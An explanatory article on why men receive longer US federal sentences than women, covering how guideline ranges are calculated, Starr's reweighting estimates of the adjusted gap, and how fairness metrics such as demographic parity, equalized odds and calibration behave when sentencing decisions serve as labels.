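# Gender gaps in criminal sentencing data and their use to test algorithmic fairness methods

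## How a sentence is reached and what a fairness test measures

In the courts that researchers have studied most, men receive longer prison sentences than women. Part of the difference remains after researchers account for the offence and the criminal record, and they disagree about what explains it. Machine-learning researchers also use sentencing records, because they need real decisions to test methods for making a model's predictions fairer between groups. The records are public, large and marked with each defendant's gender. Gender here means the male or female entry in the court record, since the files contain no finer detail.

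Much of this work uses American records. The US federal courts try offences against national law, such as drug trafficking, immigration crime and fraud. A single agency, the U.S. Sentencing Commission, documents nearly all of their sentences. Congress set it up under a 1984 statute as a bipartisan expert body inside the judicial branch. The Commission writes the guidelines that federal judges consult and publishes data on the sentences they impose.

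### One case from arrest to sentence

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federal Sentencing* (2025) works through a hypothetical bank robbery that illustrates who decides what. A man on probation for a drug offence takes $25,000 from a bank while brandishing a toy gun, and a minor he recruited drives the getaway car.

Investigators first decide whom to pursue and whom to arrest. A federal prosecutor then chooses the charge, and if it is a felony, a grand jury of citizens must normally approve it. The charge sets the limits of the punishment. Plain bank robbery carries anything from no prison to 20 years. In this case the indictment leaves out the use of a dangerous weapon, which would have raised the maximum to 25 years. The man would not appear in the Commission's data if the prosecutor had declined to charge him, because the data include only people whom a court has sentenced.

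The plea bargain comes next, and trials are rare. In fiscal year 2025, 97.7% of defendants pleaded guilty, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime*. Even in murder cases, only about a quarter went to trial. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer negotiate, and the judge is not allowed to take part. The prosecutor may agree to drop charges or not to bring them. The two sides may also agree on a recommendation about the sentence or a guideline factor, which the judge can ignore. If they agree on a specific sentence instead, it binds the judge once the judge accepts the deal. They can also include agreed facts in the deal.

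After the plea, a probation officer interviews the defendant, investigates the offence and writes a presentence report, which includes a proposed guideline calculation. Prosecution and defence can both object to it, and the judge settles whatever remains in dispute. Most of the fact-finding happens at this stage, covering facts that fix the guideline range, such as drug quantity, financial loss or the defendant's role. The judge needs only to find a fact more likely than not, may rely on hearsay, and may count related conduct that nobody charged (though, since 2024, not conduct of which a jury acquitted the defendant). The judge can therefore count the toy gun even though the prosecutor left it out of the indictment.

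The judge then converts the facts into an offence level. The guidelines grid has 43 rows for offence level and six columns for criminal history, and the cell where they meet gives the sentencing range in months, as the U.S. Sentencing Commission explains in its notes to the grid. Robbery starts at level 20. The judge adds 2 because the money came from a bank, 3 for brandishing a dangerous weapon (a toy that closely resembles a real gun counts) and 1 for a loss above $20,000. Directing an accomplice adds 2 and using a minor adds another 2, bringing the total to 30. A timely guilty plea takes off 3, the third only if the prosecutor asks for it, which leaves the man at level 27.

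The judge counts points for criminal history. An old assault conviction falls outside the time limits and adds none. The recent drug conviction adds one, and being on probation at the time of the robbery adds two more, which puts the man in category II. The range for level 27 and category II is 78 to 97 months. The criminal history category can change the range a lot. At level 12, the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025) gives 10 to 16 months for someone in category I and 30 to 37 months for someone in category VI.

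These rules change over time, so records pooled across several years reflect several versions of the scale. For example, amendments that the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2026) approved in April 2026, effective 1 November, raise the lowest loss threshold for robbery to $25,000, so the same robbery scores one level lower. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Options* (2026) confirms that the grid itself is unchanged.

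Last, the judge chooses the sentence. The judge starts from the range and must also weigh statutory factors, including the circumstances of the offence, the defendant's history and characteristics, and the need to avoid unwarranted disparities between similar defendants. Congress told the Commission to keep the guidelines entirely neutral as to sex, and to treat family ties and responsibilities as generally inappropriate grounds for recommending prison or its length. Those instructions bind the Commission when it writes the guidelines, but judges have more discretion because they must consider the whole person.

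Within 30 days of the judgment, the court sends the U.S. Sentencing Commission the charging document, any plea agreement, the presentence report, the judgment and the judge's written reasons. Commission staff code these documents into the datafile that researchers download, as the *2025 Sourcebook of Federal Sentencing Statistics* describes. Courts seal the presentence report, and most districts also seal the written reasons, so researchers see the court's coded findings but seldom the evidence behind them.

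### Mandatory minimums and *Booker*

Mandatory minimums are one of two features of the system that change how much the judge's own choice can matter. Congress sets these minimum sentences for certain offences, chiefly in drug, firearms and sex cases. Almost a quarter of federal cases carried one in fiscal year 2024. Where a minimum applies, it overrides any lower guideline range, and the U.S. Sentencing Commission describes only two ways for a judge to go below it. The first is a motion from the prosecutor stating that the defendant gave substantial assistance against somebody else; without that motion, the judge cannot go below the minimum on this ground. The second is a "safety valve" in certain drug cases, which requires a short criminal record, no violence or weapon, no death or serious injury, no leading role, and full disclosure to the government. Prosecutors therefore have considerable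 power over minimums, through the charges they bring and their decisions about whether to file the motion.

The other feature is the judge's freedom to leave the guideline range, which dates in its present form from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Booker* (2005). A jury heard that Freddie Booker had 92.5 grams of crack cocaine in a duffel bag and convicted him of possessing at least 50 grams with intent to distribute it. On those facts, the guideline range was 210 to 262 months. The judge then found it more likely than not that Booker had possessed another 566 grams and had obstructed justice, which raised the range to 360 months to life. The judge had to sentence within that range and gave Booker 360 months, 98 more than the jury's facts alone would have allowed.

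One majority of the Court held that this violated the right to a jury trial, because the rules bound the judge. A different majority chose the remedy. It struck out the provision that made the guidelines binding, which left them "effectively advisory", rather than requiring juries to find all such facts. Judges still find facts by the lower standard and must still calculate the range, but they may then sentence above or below it. An appeal court reviews whether the result is reasonable. A sentence from 2004 and one from 2006 can therefore fall in the same cell of the grid even though they were set under quite different rules.

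### The raw gap in fiscal year 2025

Courts reported 66,662 cases to the Commission for fiscal year 2025, which ran from October 2024 to September 2025. Women accounted for 7,861 of them, or 12%. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Federally Sentenced Women* compares them with the men:

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Average sentence | 33 months | 53 months |
| Sentenced to prison | 81% | 95% |
| Lowest criminal history category | 71% | 47% |
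| Reduction for having no criminal history points | 49% | 26% |
| Offence with a mandatory minimum | 19% | 23% |
| Offence involving weapons | 9% | 13% |
| Average guideline minimum | 51 months | 65 months |

The raw gap, the difference in average outcomes before any adjustment, is therefore 20 months of sentence length and 14 percentage points in the use of prison. It does not measure unequal treatment, because criminal history is one of the grid's two axes and a far larger share of women than men were in its most lenient column. A judge who applied the grid mechanically, without knowing anyone's gender, would still have given women shorter sentences on average.

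The gap also varies by type of crime. Among people sentenced for drug trafficking, 91% of women and 98% of men went to prison, compared with 69% of women and 95% of men sentenced for firearms offences. These comparisons are still crude, since a firearms case can be anything from one unlawfully held pistol to a trafficking operation.

The average guideline minimums for men and women differ by 14 months and the average sentences by 20, but the extra 6 months are not a reliable measure of what judges added to the gap. The guideline minimum depends on charging, bargaining and fact-finding, and officials may have treated men and women differently at any of those stages. Some changes made after the calculation also have lawful grounds that have little to do with the judge's attitude. For example, 17% of the women received a reduction for substantial assistance, which cut their sentences by 63%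 on average. Researchers who want to compare like with like estimate an adjusted gap, the difference between men and women who match on stated case characteristics, and the result depends heavily on which characteristics they choose.

### What a fairness test computes

A predictive model estimates the outcome of a case from its facts. The *label* is the recorded outcome that the model is trained to predict, such as whether the defendant went to prison. The *protected attribute*, here gender, defines the groups across which researchers compare the model's results. A *fairness method* is a change to the model's data, training or output that reduces a measured difference between the groups. A *benchmark* is a shared dataset and measure that teams can use to compare their methods, usually by reporting how accurate the model remains and how much of the difference is left.

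Deleting the gender column does not remove gender bias from a model. Sargent and Weber (2021), in *Identifying biases in legal data*, dismiss it as a naive first idea because a model can typically infer a protected characteristic from the other columns. Removing the bias first requires measuring the difference between men and women, and the several available measures give conflicting results.

This invented example has 20 men and 10 women. A model gives each person a score $S$, its estimate of the probability of prison, and predicts prison ($\hat Y = 1$) when the score is above 0.5. The label $Y$ is 1 if the court sent the person to prison. $A$ is the person's gender, $m$ for men and $w$ for women.

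| Group | Score | Prediction | Defendants | Went to prison | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.8 | Prison | 15 | 12 | 3 |
| Men | 0.2 | No prison | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Women | 0.8 | Prison | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Women | 0.2 | No prison | 5 | 1 | 4 |

*Demographic parity* requires the predicted outcome to be equally frequent in each group:

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=m) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=w)$$

The model predicts prison for 15 of 20 men (75%) and 5 of 10 women (50%), so it misses parity by 25 percentage points. The parity formula does not use the label. The invented court imprisoned 13 of the men (65%) and 5 of the women (50%), a gap of 15 points, so the model widened the gap it learned from.

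*Equalized odds* brings the label in. It requires the groups to match both among people who went to prison and among people who did not:

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=m, Y=y) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=w, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y=0 \text{ and } y=1$$

With $y=1$, this compares true positive rates, which are 92% for men (12 of 13) and 80% for women (4 of 5). With $y=0$, it compares false positive rates, which are 43% for men (3 of 7) and 20% for women (1 of 5). The model fails both comparisons because the rates differ between men and women.

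*Equal opportunity* is a weaker version that keeps only the true positive half:

$$P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=m, Y=1) = P(\hat Y=1 \mid A=w, Y=1)$$

Here the gap is 12 points, but it depends on which outcome is coded as positive. If "no prison" is coded as 1, equal opportunity compares how often the model correctly predicted "no prison" for the men and women the court did not imprison. It did so for 4 of 7 men (57%) and 4 of 5 women (80%), so the same model and the same people now give a gap of 23 points. Sargent and Weber use favourable outcomes, namely release on bail without an upfront payment and a reduced charge, so a test of the same name that codes prison as 1 measures something different.

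*Calibration* concerns the score itself. A given score should correspond to the same observed frequency in each group:

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=m) = P(Y=1 \mid S=s, A=w) \quad \text{for every score } s$$

Among people with a score of 0.8, 12 of 15 men and 4 of 5 women went to prison, which is 80% of each group. Among those with a score of 0.2, 1 in 5 men and 1 in 5 women did. The model is therefore perfectly calibrated, but it fails every other test.

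This is no accident of the numbers. Suppose somebody repaired the model so that both groups had a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20%. Because 65% of the men and 50% of the women have the label 1, a prediction of prison would now come true for 88% of the men who receive it and for 80% of the women:

$$\frac{0.65 \times 0.8}{0.65 \times 0.8 + 0.35 \times 0.2} \approx 0.88 \qquad \frac{0.5 \times 0.8}{0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2} = 0.80$$

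When the groups differ in how often the label is 1, a model can have both equal error rates and calibration only if it makes no errors.

Forcing demographic parity also makes other measures worse. The crudest way to do it is to pick 5 of the 15 high-scoring men at random and switch their prediction to "no prison", so that the model predicts prison for half of each group. On average, 4 of those 5 men did go to prison. The men's true positive rate therefore falls to 8 of 13 (62%), below the women's 80%, and the equal opportunity gap reverses direction and grows from 12 points to 18. The number of correct predictions falls from 24 of 30 to 21.

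All these formulas need a yes-or-no outcome. Sentence length is measured in months, so the researcher has to choose a cutoff or use a different measure. Sargent and Weber gave this as a reason for studying bail and charge reductions instead. Splitting sentences into prison and no prison works badly in the federal data, where 95% of men and 81% of women go to prison. A model that predicts prison for everyone is right about 93% of the time, and it satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds exactly because it makes the same prediction for everyone. High accuracy and a tiny fairness gap on such a label may therefore mean very little.

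### When the label is a decision

In sentencing data, the label records what a judge decided after a prosecutor and a probation officer had done their part, and the open question is whether these people treated men and women equally. In lending, by contrast, the label can record whether a borrower repaid, which doesn't depend on the bank's opinion of the borrower.

Equalized odds, equal opportunity and calibration all assume that the label is correct. A model that reproduced all 30 invented decisions exactly would have a true positive rate of 100% and a false positive rate of zero for both genders, so it would pass all three tests while copying any favouritism the court had shown. Demographic parity would still show the 15-point gap, but the gap would be the same if the men had simply committed worse crimes.

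One woman in the table had a score of 0.8 and stayed out of prison, so the tests count the model's prediction for her as a mistake. Perhaps a man with the same file would have gone to prison, in which case the model's prediction was right given the file and the court was lenient because she was a woman. Correcting her label on that assumption lowers the women's false positive rate from 20% to zero and widens the gap between men and women on that measure from 23 to 43 percentage points. Or perhaps the court was too harsh on some of the men, and their labels should be corrected instead. The judge may also have known something about her that the file does not contain, and the table can't show which of these explanations is right.

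Sargent and Weber account for this problem in their design. They fit one model to past decisions and call it a "typical" judge, add a fairness constraint to a second model and call it a "fair" judge, and use the distance between the two to measure bias in the records. This is more candid than treating past decisions as correct answers. But the "fair" judge was trained on the same decisions, and it is fair only by whichever formula the researchers imposed.

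The inputs have the same weakness as the label. The recorded charge, drug quantity and role in the offence all reflect people's choices, even though they look like facts about the crime. If prosecutors were more willing to drop a weapon charge against a woman, her file would show a less serious case, and a comparison of men and women with the same recorded charge would not detect this leniency.

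## Measuring the gap in sentences and charges

Studies of the same federal courts have put the adjusted gap at about 10%, about 30% and more than 60%. Mustard (2001), in *Racial, Ethnic, and Gender Disparities in Sentencing*, examined 77,236 federal offenders and found sentences around 10% longer for men. Sarnikar, Sorensen and Oaxaca (2007), in *Do You Receive a Lighter Prison Sentence Because You Are a Woman?*, found a gap of around 30%. Both studies compared men and women who had the same criminal history and the same guideline offence level at the end of the process.

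The highest figure comes from *Estimating Gender Disparities in Federal Criminal Cases* (2012), by the law professor Sonja Starr. Starr objected that the offence level is a poor control variable because prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges have already shaped it by the time of sentencing. If they treat women more leniently before then, comparing men and women at the same offence level misses that leniency. She therefore compared men and women whose cases looked alike at arrest.

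The choice also affects where a researcher finds the gap. Mustard concluded that it came mainly from sentences outside the guideline range rather than from differences within it. But a researcher who compares defendants in the same grid cell can find a gap only in those two places.

### Linking arrests to sentences

Records of a federal case are split among several agencies. The U.S. Marshals Service books the person and records the arrest offence, the prosecutors keep an investigation file, the courts' administrative office lists the initial and final charges, and the Sentencing Commission codes the sentence. Starr used linking files from the Bureau of Justice Statistics to join these four sets of records for people sentenced in fiscal years 2001 to 2009. Some cases dropped out at each join (19% at the first, 7% and 10% at the next two), but the rates were similar for men and women.

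Starr excluded immigration cases, where the main issue is usually deportation. She also excluded offence types in which more than 95% of the people arrested were men, because they included too few women for comparison. These were weapons offences, sex and pornography offences, conservation offences (mostly illegal hunting and fishing) and family offences (mostly unpaid support). She applied the exclusions to the arrest offence rather than the charge, so prosecutors' choices could not affect who was in the sample. Her results therefore do not cover people arrested for weapons offences, even though men and women in firearms cases were imprisoned at widely different rates in 2025.

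The sample contains 231,694 people, 19% of them women. Drug crimes make up 59% of cases, and property crime and fraud another 28%. With non-custodial sentences counted as zero, men's sentences averaged 64 months and women's 25, a raw gap of 39 months. Courts sent 86% of the men and 64% of the women to prison.

People who never reach sentencing could distort the comparison, so Starr also checked the earlier steps. Prosecutors brought 92.2% of arrested men before a district judge, compared with an estimated 90.7% of comparable women. Of those, 93.2% of men and 91.4% of comparable women were convicted of more than a petty offence. She judged that these differences probably make the sentencing gap look slightly smaller than it is, and did not correct for them.

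### Reweighting men and women to match

Starr's main method is *inverse propensity weighting*, which gives some people in the data more weight than others so that men and women have the same mix of recorded characteristics. An invented example with one characteristic, the arrest offence, shows the steps.

| Arrest offence | Men | Men's average | Women | Women's average | Share male | Weight per man | Weight per woman |
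|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 80 | 60 months | 20 | 40 months | 0.8 | 1.25 | 5 |
| Fraud | 20 | 20 months | 30 | 15 months | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.67 |

The raw average sentences are 52 months for men and 25 for women, a gap of 27 months. Part of the gap exists because most of the men committed drug offences and most of the women committed fraud.

The first step is to estimate each person's *propensity score* $p$, the probability that someone with their characteristics is male. Here it is the share of men in each row. Starr had too many combinations of characteristics for that, so she estimated the score with a logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes. Her control variables were the arrest offence, criminal history, race, age, education, citizenship and whether the case had several defendants. The marshals use 430 arrest codes. She merged similar ones and split some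 drug codes by type of drug, which left 123 groups.

Next, each man receives the weight $1/p$ and each woman $1/(1-p)$. A woman in a drug case counts five times because only 20 of the 100 defendants in that row are women. The 80 men in drug cases count as 100 people, and so do the 20 women. In fraud cases, the men count as 50 people and so do the women. Both groups now have the same mix of offences as all 150 defendants.

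The last step subtracts the women's weighted average sentence from the men's:

$$\frac{\sum_{\text{men}} Y_i/p_i}{\sum_{\text{men}} 1/p_i}-\frac{\sum_{\text{women}} Y_i/(1-p_i)}{\sum_{\text{women}} 1/(1-p_i)}$$

$Y_i$ is sentence length in months. In the example the averages come to 46.7 and 31.7 months, so the adjusted gap is 15 months.

A researcher can also ask how much longer the women's sentences would have been if the courts had treated them like men. To answer this, the researcher keeps the women's mix of offences and gives each man the weight $(1-p)/p$, which makes the men's average 36 months against the women's 25. The gap falls to 11 months because more of the women were in fraud cases, where the difference is smaller. Both this estimate and the earlier one are correct, but they apply to different groups of people.

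In Starr's data, the adjusted gap across all defendants is 23.2 months. The women's weighted average sentence is 36.6 months, so men's sentences are 63% longer. For the women's cases alone, the gap is 15.3 months on an average of 25.2, or 61%. For the men's cases alone, it is 25.1 months, or 64%. The gap in months is much larger for the men's cases because they carry longer sentences to begin with, but the percentages are almost the same.

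The method depends on finding women who resemble the men. A woman whose characteristics give her a 97% predicted probability of being male would count 33 times, so a few unusual women could drive the result. Starr repeated the estimate without anyone whose predicted probability was above about 93%, which removed 21% of the men and 4% of the women, and the gap fell only to 59%. The gap was 62% when she dropped people in the three highest criminal history categories.

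The estimate changed little in other checks. For the women in the sample, the gap was 58% in drug cases and 54% in property, fraud and regulatory cases. It was 62% before *Booker* and 60% after, although Starr did not try to separate the effect of the ruling from other trends. Adding details from the arresting officers' notes, such as guns or drug seizures, barely changed the gap.

But weighting balances only what the records contain. The arrest code for wire fraud is the same whether the loss was small or enormous, so if women tended to commit smaller frauds, part of the 63% gap reflects differences in the crimes rather than in how officials treated them. The drug codes also omit quantity. Prosecutors' files record the quantity seized, but reliably only for arrests before fiscal year 2004. Among those cases, controlling for quantity reduced the gap from 58% to 54%.

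Controlling for criminal history can also hide part of the gap. If an earlier prosecutor spared a woman a conviction, she has a shorter record today, and comparing her with men who have similar records leaves that earlier leniency out of the measured gap.

### Comparing only people in prison

Many sentencing studies use a *two-part model*, in which one part estimates who goes to prison and the other estimates sentence length for those who do. Researchers then don't have to decide how many months of prison a fine or probation is worth. They can also use the logarithm of sentence length, which suits a system where most factors raise a sentence by a percentage.

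Starr also ran this model to make her results comparable with earlier work. The average man in her sample had an 86% chance of prison, and a comparable woman had a 74% chance. She reports that among people in prison, men's sentences were about 34% longer. But that figure is a coefficient of 0.347 on the logarithm of sentence length, which converts to a difference of 41%, since $e^{0.347}\approx1.41$.

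The length estimate has a problem with *sample selection*, meaning that gender affects who is in the comparison. Suppose ten men and ten women have identical cases. The judge imprisons seven of the women for 40 months each. The judge gives the seven matching men 50 months each and also imprisons two more men, whose cases are milder, for 5 months each. The average sentence among the imprisoned men is

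$$\frac{7\times50+2\times5}{9}=40\text{ months}$$

which is exactly the women's average. The length comparison shows no gap at all, although the judge treated nine of the ten men more harshly than the women with the same cases. If everybody stays in the sample and a sentence without prison counts as zero, the men average 36 months and the women 28.

The two extra men pull the average down, and a researcher with real data cannot tell which men they are. Starr could estimate how many there were, because her model predicts how many of the imprisoned men would have avoided prison at women's rates. The answer was about 23,000, or one in seven. She removed that number of men from the sample under three different assumptions about who they were:

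| Men removed | Coefficient | Starr's percentage | Converted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.347 | 34% | 41% |
| Those who most reduce the estimated gap | 0.669 | 67% | 95% |
| Those with the shortest prison sentences | 0.629 | 63% | 88% |
| A random selection of those with two years or less | 0.497 | 47% | 64% |

Starr again treats the coefficients as percentages, and her 47% does not quite match the 0.497 in her table. She presents removing the men who most reduce the gap as close to a worst case. The other two assumptions are more realistic, since gender probably tips the decision more often in borderline cases. She doesn't offer any of the three as a corrected estimate, but they make it hard to treat the original 34% as more than a lower bound.

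The 34% and 63% figures are consistent, as a rough calculation shows. Men were 1.16 times as likely as comparable women to go to prison (86% against 74%), and those who went received sentences about 1.41 times as long. Multiplying the two gives about 1.64, close to the 63% gap found when everyone stays in the sample.

Researchers can also keep everybody in a single Tobit model, as Sarnikar and colleagues did. The model treats a sentence without prison as an unknown value below a cutoff the researcher chooses. With the logarithm of sentence length as the outcome, Starr found a gap of 128% with a cutoff of half a day and 72% with a cutoff of one month. Both cutoffs are defensible, so the Tobit result is not very informative here. Counting sentences without prison as zero months is simpler, and it is accurate if the question is how much time people spend in prison.

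Sample selection also affects studies of state courts. *Comparing Apples to Oranges* (Butcher, Park and Piehl, 2017) used 119,081 felony convictions in Kansas from 1998 to 2011. Women were 20 percentage points less likely than men to go to prison for non-drug crimes and 14 points less likely for drug crimes. The gap fell to 5 or 6 points when the offence of conviction, criminal history and other case facts were held equal. That is still large compared with the women's imprisonment rate for non-drug crimes, which was 12%.

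Among people in prison for non-drug crimes, women's sentences were 44% shorter than men's before adjustment and 2% shorter after it. The 2% may understate the difference in how Kansas judges treat men and women, because judges may require a more serious case to imprison a woman than a man. The women in prison would then have more serious cases than the records show. Butcher and colleagues infer from the adjusted gaps that women in prison are a more adversely selected group than the men.

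### Replacing the arrest offence with the offence level

Starr also tested her objection to earlier studies by replacing the arrest offence with the final guideline offence level, while keeping the same people and weighting. The gap for women fell 63%, from 15.3 months to 5.7.

This 63% matches the headline figure only by coincidence. The headline figure compares men's sentences with women's (23.2 months on top of 36.6), while this one compares two estimates of the gap (9.7 months less than 15.3). A reader who confuses them might think that controlling for the offence level removes the whole gap, when men's sentences remain 22% longer than the women's average.

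That 22% is between the earlier estimates of 10% and 30%, so most of the difference between Starr's estimate and the earlier ones comes from the control variable rather than from her sample or weighting.

The estimate shrinks because the offence level already reflects much of what happened after arrest. Two people arrested for the same kind of fraud might end up at offence levels 20 and 16 because the court found that the second caused a smaller loss and played a minor role. Starr's main method compares these two people with each other. A comparison at equal offence levels instead compares each of them with other people at the same level, so the measured gap excludes the four-level difference.

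Whether a difference in offence levels should count towards the gap depends on its cause. If the second person caused a smaller loss, the difference reflects the crime, and the offence level is the better control. If the prosecutor agreed to a generous version of the facts, the difference is part of the gap. The 15.3 months include real differences between crimes that the arrest codes miss, and the 5.7 months exclude any favouritism in how officials settled the facts. Police may also have treated men and women differently when they chose whom to arrest and for what. Neither number covers that, so the two can't be treated as upper and lower limits.

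### Where the gap arises

To find the stages at which the gap arises, Starr added the control variables in the order in which officials make the decisions. She measured how much of the gap disappeared at each step and attributed that part to the corresponding stage. The gaps in this table are in months and refer to the women's sentences.

| Characteristics held equal | Gap, non-drug cases | Gap, drug cases |
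|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9 | 38.9 |
| Arrest offence, criminal history and other characteristics known before charging | 7.9 | 23.4 |
| The above, plus the severity of the initial charges | 7.2 | – |
| The above, plus the severity of the charges at conviction | 6.9 | 15.6 |
| The above, plus the final offence level | 2.1 | 8.7 |

In non-drug cases, characteristics known before charging account for 19 months of the 27-month gap. The remaining 7.9 months arose between arrest and sentence. The initial charges account for about 9% of this remainder, charge bargaining for 4%, fact-finding for 60% and the final sentence for 27%.

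Although almost everybody pleads guilty, charge bargaining seems to contribute little to the gap. Prosecutors dropped the lead charge in only 17% of Starr's cases, and the two sides also bargain over facts. The financial loss could account for up to 20% of the 7.9-month gap, and the defendant's role for up to 14%.

Starr describes prosecutors as driving fact-finding, although the judge formally decides. Her main evidence is a 1996 survey in which 92% of judges said their findings infrequently or never differed from the plea agreement. The survey is old and relies on judges' descriptions of their own habits. Her breakdown shows the stage at which the gap appears, but not necessarily who caused it.

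For drug cases, Starr could not separate the initial charge from charge bargaining, so she used the mandatory minimum at conviction for both. It accounts for 33% of the 23.4-month gap, fact-finding for 30% and the final sentence for 37%. In her discussion, Starr puts the mandatory minimum's share at 29.5%, but this appears to be a slip. The gap falls by 7.8 months, or 33.4%, when she adds the mandatory minimum to the analysis, and 29.5% is the share for fact-finding in her table.

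Starr (2015) published the study under the same title in the *American Law and Economics Review*, with a more cautious summary. The summary describes the gaps as "unexplained" and traces most of them to charging, plea bargaining and fact-finding combined. The shares in the working paper are consistent with this in both drug and non-drug cases.

The order of the steps affects the shares, because when two stages overlap, the method attributes the overlap to the earlier one. Starr defends this by arguing that earlier decisions limit later ones, so a judge should not be blamed for a difference that already existed when the case arrived. The argument is sound for legal cases, but it means that the 27% attributed to the final sentence is only what remains after every earlier stage has been counted.

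The shares also describe average sentence length, and they change as sentences get longer. Judges' final decisions matter more for short sentences, and especially for whether someone goes to prison at all, while fact-finding matters more for long ones. A fairness test that uses prison as a yes-or-no label therefore measures a different part of the process from one that predicts sentence length in months.

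The breakdown of the gender gap also does not apply to other protected attributes. In *Racial Disparity in Federal Criminal Sentences*, Rehavi and Starr applied a similar approach to the same linked data. They found an adjusted gap of almost 10% between Black and white men and traced most of it to the initial charges.

### Turning charges into numbers

Part of the gap arises before sentencing, so researchers can also study charge severity as an outcome. To do this, they need a number for each charge, and there is no single obvious one in the law.

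The most obvious measure of a charge's severity is the statutory maximum sentence, which is 240 months for plain bank robbery and 300 months for bank robbery with a dangerous weapon. Another is the mandatory minimum, which is the same for both. Starr coded both measures and added a third, based on the guideline sentence that the charges would produce if the judge found no further facts. She converted offence levels to months using the low end of the range in the harshest criminal history column, whatever the person's actual record. Level 12 becomes 30 months for everybody, so the scale reflects only the charge.

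The court data contained a severity field, but Starr found it unreliable. It apparently used the highest maximum sentence anywhere in a statute, even one that rarely applies. For example, it listed a maximum of life imprisonment for every health care fraud charge, although that applies only when the fraud leads to a death.

She researched how prosecutors normally use each statute and checked the other charges in the case for evidence. Suppose a burglary charge carries 10 years, or 20 if someone was seriously injured. If the same person also faces an assault charge that requires proof of serious injury, the prosecutor must be alleging an injury, so the burglary counts as 20 years. Additional charges normally don't increase the total, because federal sentences usually run at the same time.

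Some jurisdictions rank felonies by severity, but the steps between ranks are not equal in size. Kansas puts non-drug felonies on a scale from 10 (least severe) to 1. According to the grid that Butcher and colleagues reproduce, the recommended sentence for somebody with little or no record is 6 months at both level 10 and level 9, but it rises from 59 months at level 3 to 117 at level 2. A regression that enters the level as a number treats these two steps as equal. It is safer to treat each level as its own category or to convert levels into recommended months.

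Errors in these scales can also lead researchers to attribute part of the gap to the wrong stage. If the charge scale misses a real difference between two charges, controlling for it removes too little of the gap. Controlling for the final offence level then removes some of the rest, which is attributed to fact-finding. Starr's 9% for initial charges in non-drug cases may be too low for this reason.

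The simplest outcome is a yes-or-no label for whether prosecutors reduced the charge, which Sargent and Weber used. It ignores the size of the reduction and depends on the initial charge. If a prosecutor charges a man with a serious felony and later settles for a lesser one, but charges a woman with only the lesser felony from the start, the label counts a reduction for him and none for her, although both end up with the same charge. Starr therefore argues that results on charge bargaining mean little without the initial charges. On her scales, women received modestly larger reductions than men.

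### How the final charge can hide a gap

In this invented example, police arrest 100 men and 100 women for the same felony. The defendants have identical records and did the same thing. Prosecutors reduce the charge for 20 of the men and 50 of the women. Judges then ignore gender and sentence defendants to 40 months for the felony and 10 for the reduced charge.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Convicted of the felony (40 months) | 80 | 50 |
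| Convicted of the reduced charge (10 months) | 20 | 50 |
| Average sentence | 34 months | 25 months |

Among people arrested for the same offence, the gap is 9 months. Among people with the same final charge, it is zero, because everyone convicted of the felony received 40 months and everyone else received 10. Both calculations are correct, but the first includes everything that happened after arrest, while the second includes only what the judges did.

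A predictive model has the same problem. Given the final charge, it can predict all 200 sentences perfectly without using gender. A researcher who removed the gender column and saw no loss of accuracy might conclude that gender played no part in these cases, even though gender was the only reason for the 9-month gap.

Controlling for the final charge can even reverse the gap. Suppose that half the men and half the women had committed a serious version of the felony and the other half a minor one. Prosecutors reduce the charge in all 50 of the women's minor cases but in only 20 of the men's. Judges give 50 months for a serious felony, 30 for a minor one that is still a felony on paper, and 10 for a reduced charge, again without regard to gender. The men now average 36 months and the women 30. But among people convicted of the felony, the men's average is

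$$\frac{50\times50+30\times30}{80}=42.5\text{ months}$$

and the women's is 50, because only serious cases are left among them. A researcher who controlled for the final charge would report that judges were harsher on women. The two extra men in the prison example distorted that comparison in the same way, since leniency at one stage changes who is left to compare at the next.

The arrest offence can also mislead. Suppose that 50 of the women in the table but only 20 of the men had really committed a minor version of the crime, which the arrest code does not distinguish. If prosecutors reduced exactly those charges, the table would show the same numbers, including the 9-month gap, even though nobody had treated men and women differently. Distinguishing this from unequal treatment requires information about the crimes themselves. Starr's attempts to find such information bear on the question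 of how much of the gap is unfair.

### Studies of the charging decision

Police may treat men and women differently before an arrest, so Starr's objection to controlling for earlier decisions seems to cast doubt on any study that starts with people under arrest. *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) shows when such a study can still work.

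They start from an experiment that a researcher could imagine running. After an arrest, but before the prosecutor reads the case file, somebody changes the gender written in the file. The effect of gender on charging is the average difference this makes to the prosecutor's decision:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y(m)-Y(w)\mid\text{arrested}\,]$$

$Y(m)$ is 1 if the prosecutor would charge the person when the file describes a man, and $Y(w)$ is defined the same way for a woman. The gender in the file is switched after the arrest, so police prejudice cannot distort the comparison. Prejudice may have affected who was arrested and what the officer wrote, but the file the prosecutor receives is otherwise the same in both cases.

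Without the experiment, a researcher can compare men and women with matching files, calculate the difference in charging rates within each set of matches, and average those differences, weighting each by the number of people in the set. This gives the right answer if every kind of file exists for both men and women, and if men and women whose recorded facts match don't differ systematically in anything else that affects the prosecutor's decision. Gaebler and colleagues call the second condition *subset ignorability* because it has to hold only within the subset of people who were arrested.

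They applied this to 34,871 felony arrests in a large US county between 2013 and 2019. Prosecutors charged 51% of the men and 45% of the women. Adjusting for criminal history, the alleged offences, place and time, weapons, body-camera footage and other facts reduced the gap to 2.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 3.7). They used linear regression because the files contained too many details for exact matching.

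The data lacked some things that prosecutors knew, such as forensic evidence. Gaebler and colleagues therefore calculated how strongly a missing fact would have to be related to both gender and charging to reverse the result. A fact as informative as the person's criminal history, or as whether a weapon was involved, would not be enough. One as informative as the alleged offences or the district would come close, and one as informative as everything except the alleged offences could reverse it. The researchers conclude that gender had a limited effect on charging in this county, which seems fair, although the direction of the 2.5-point gap is not certain.

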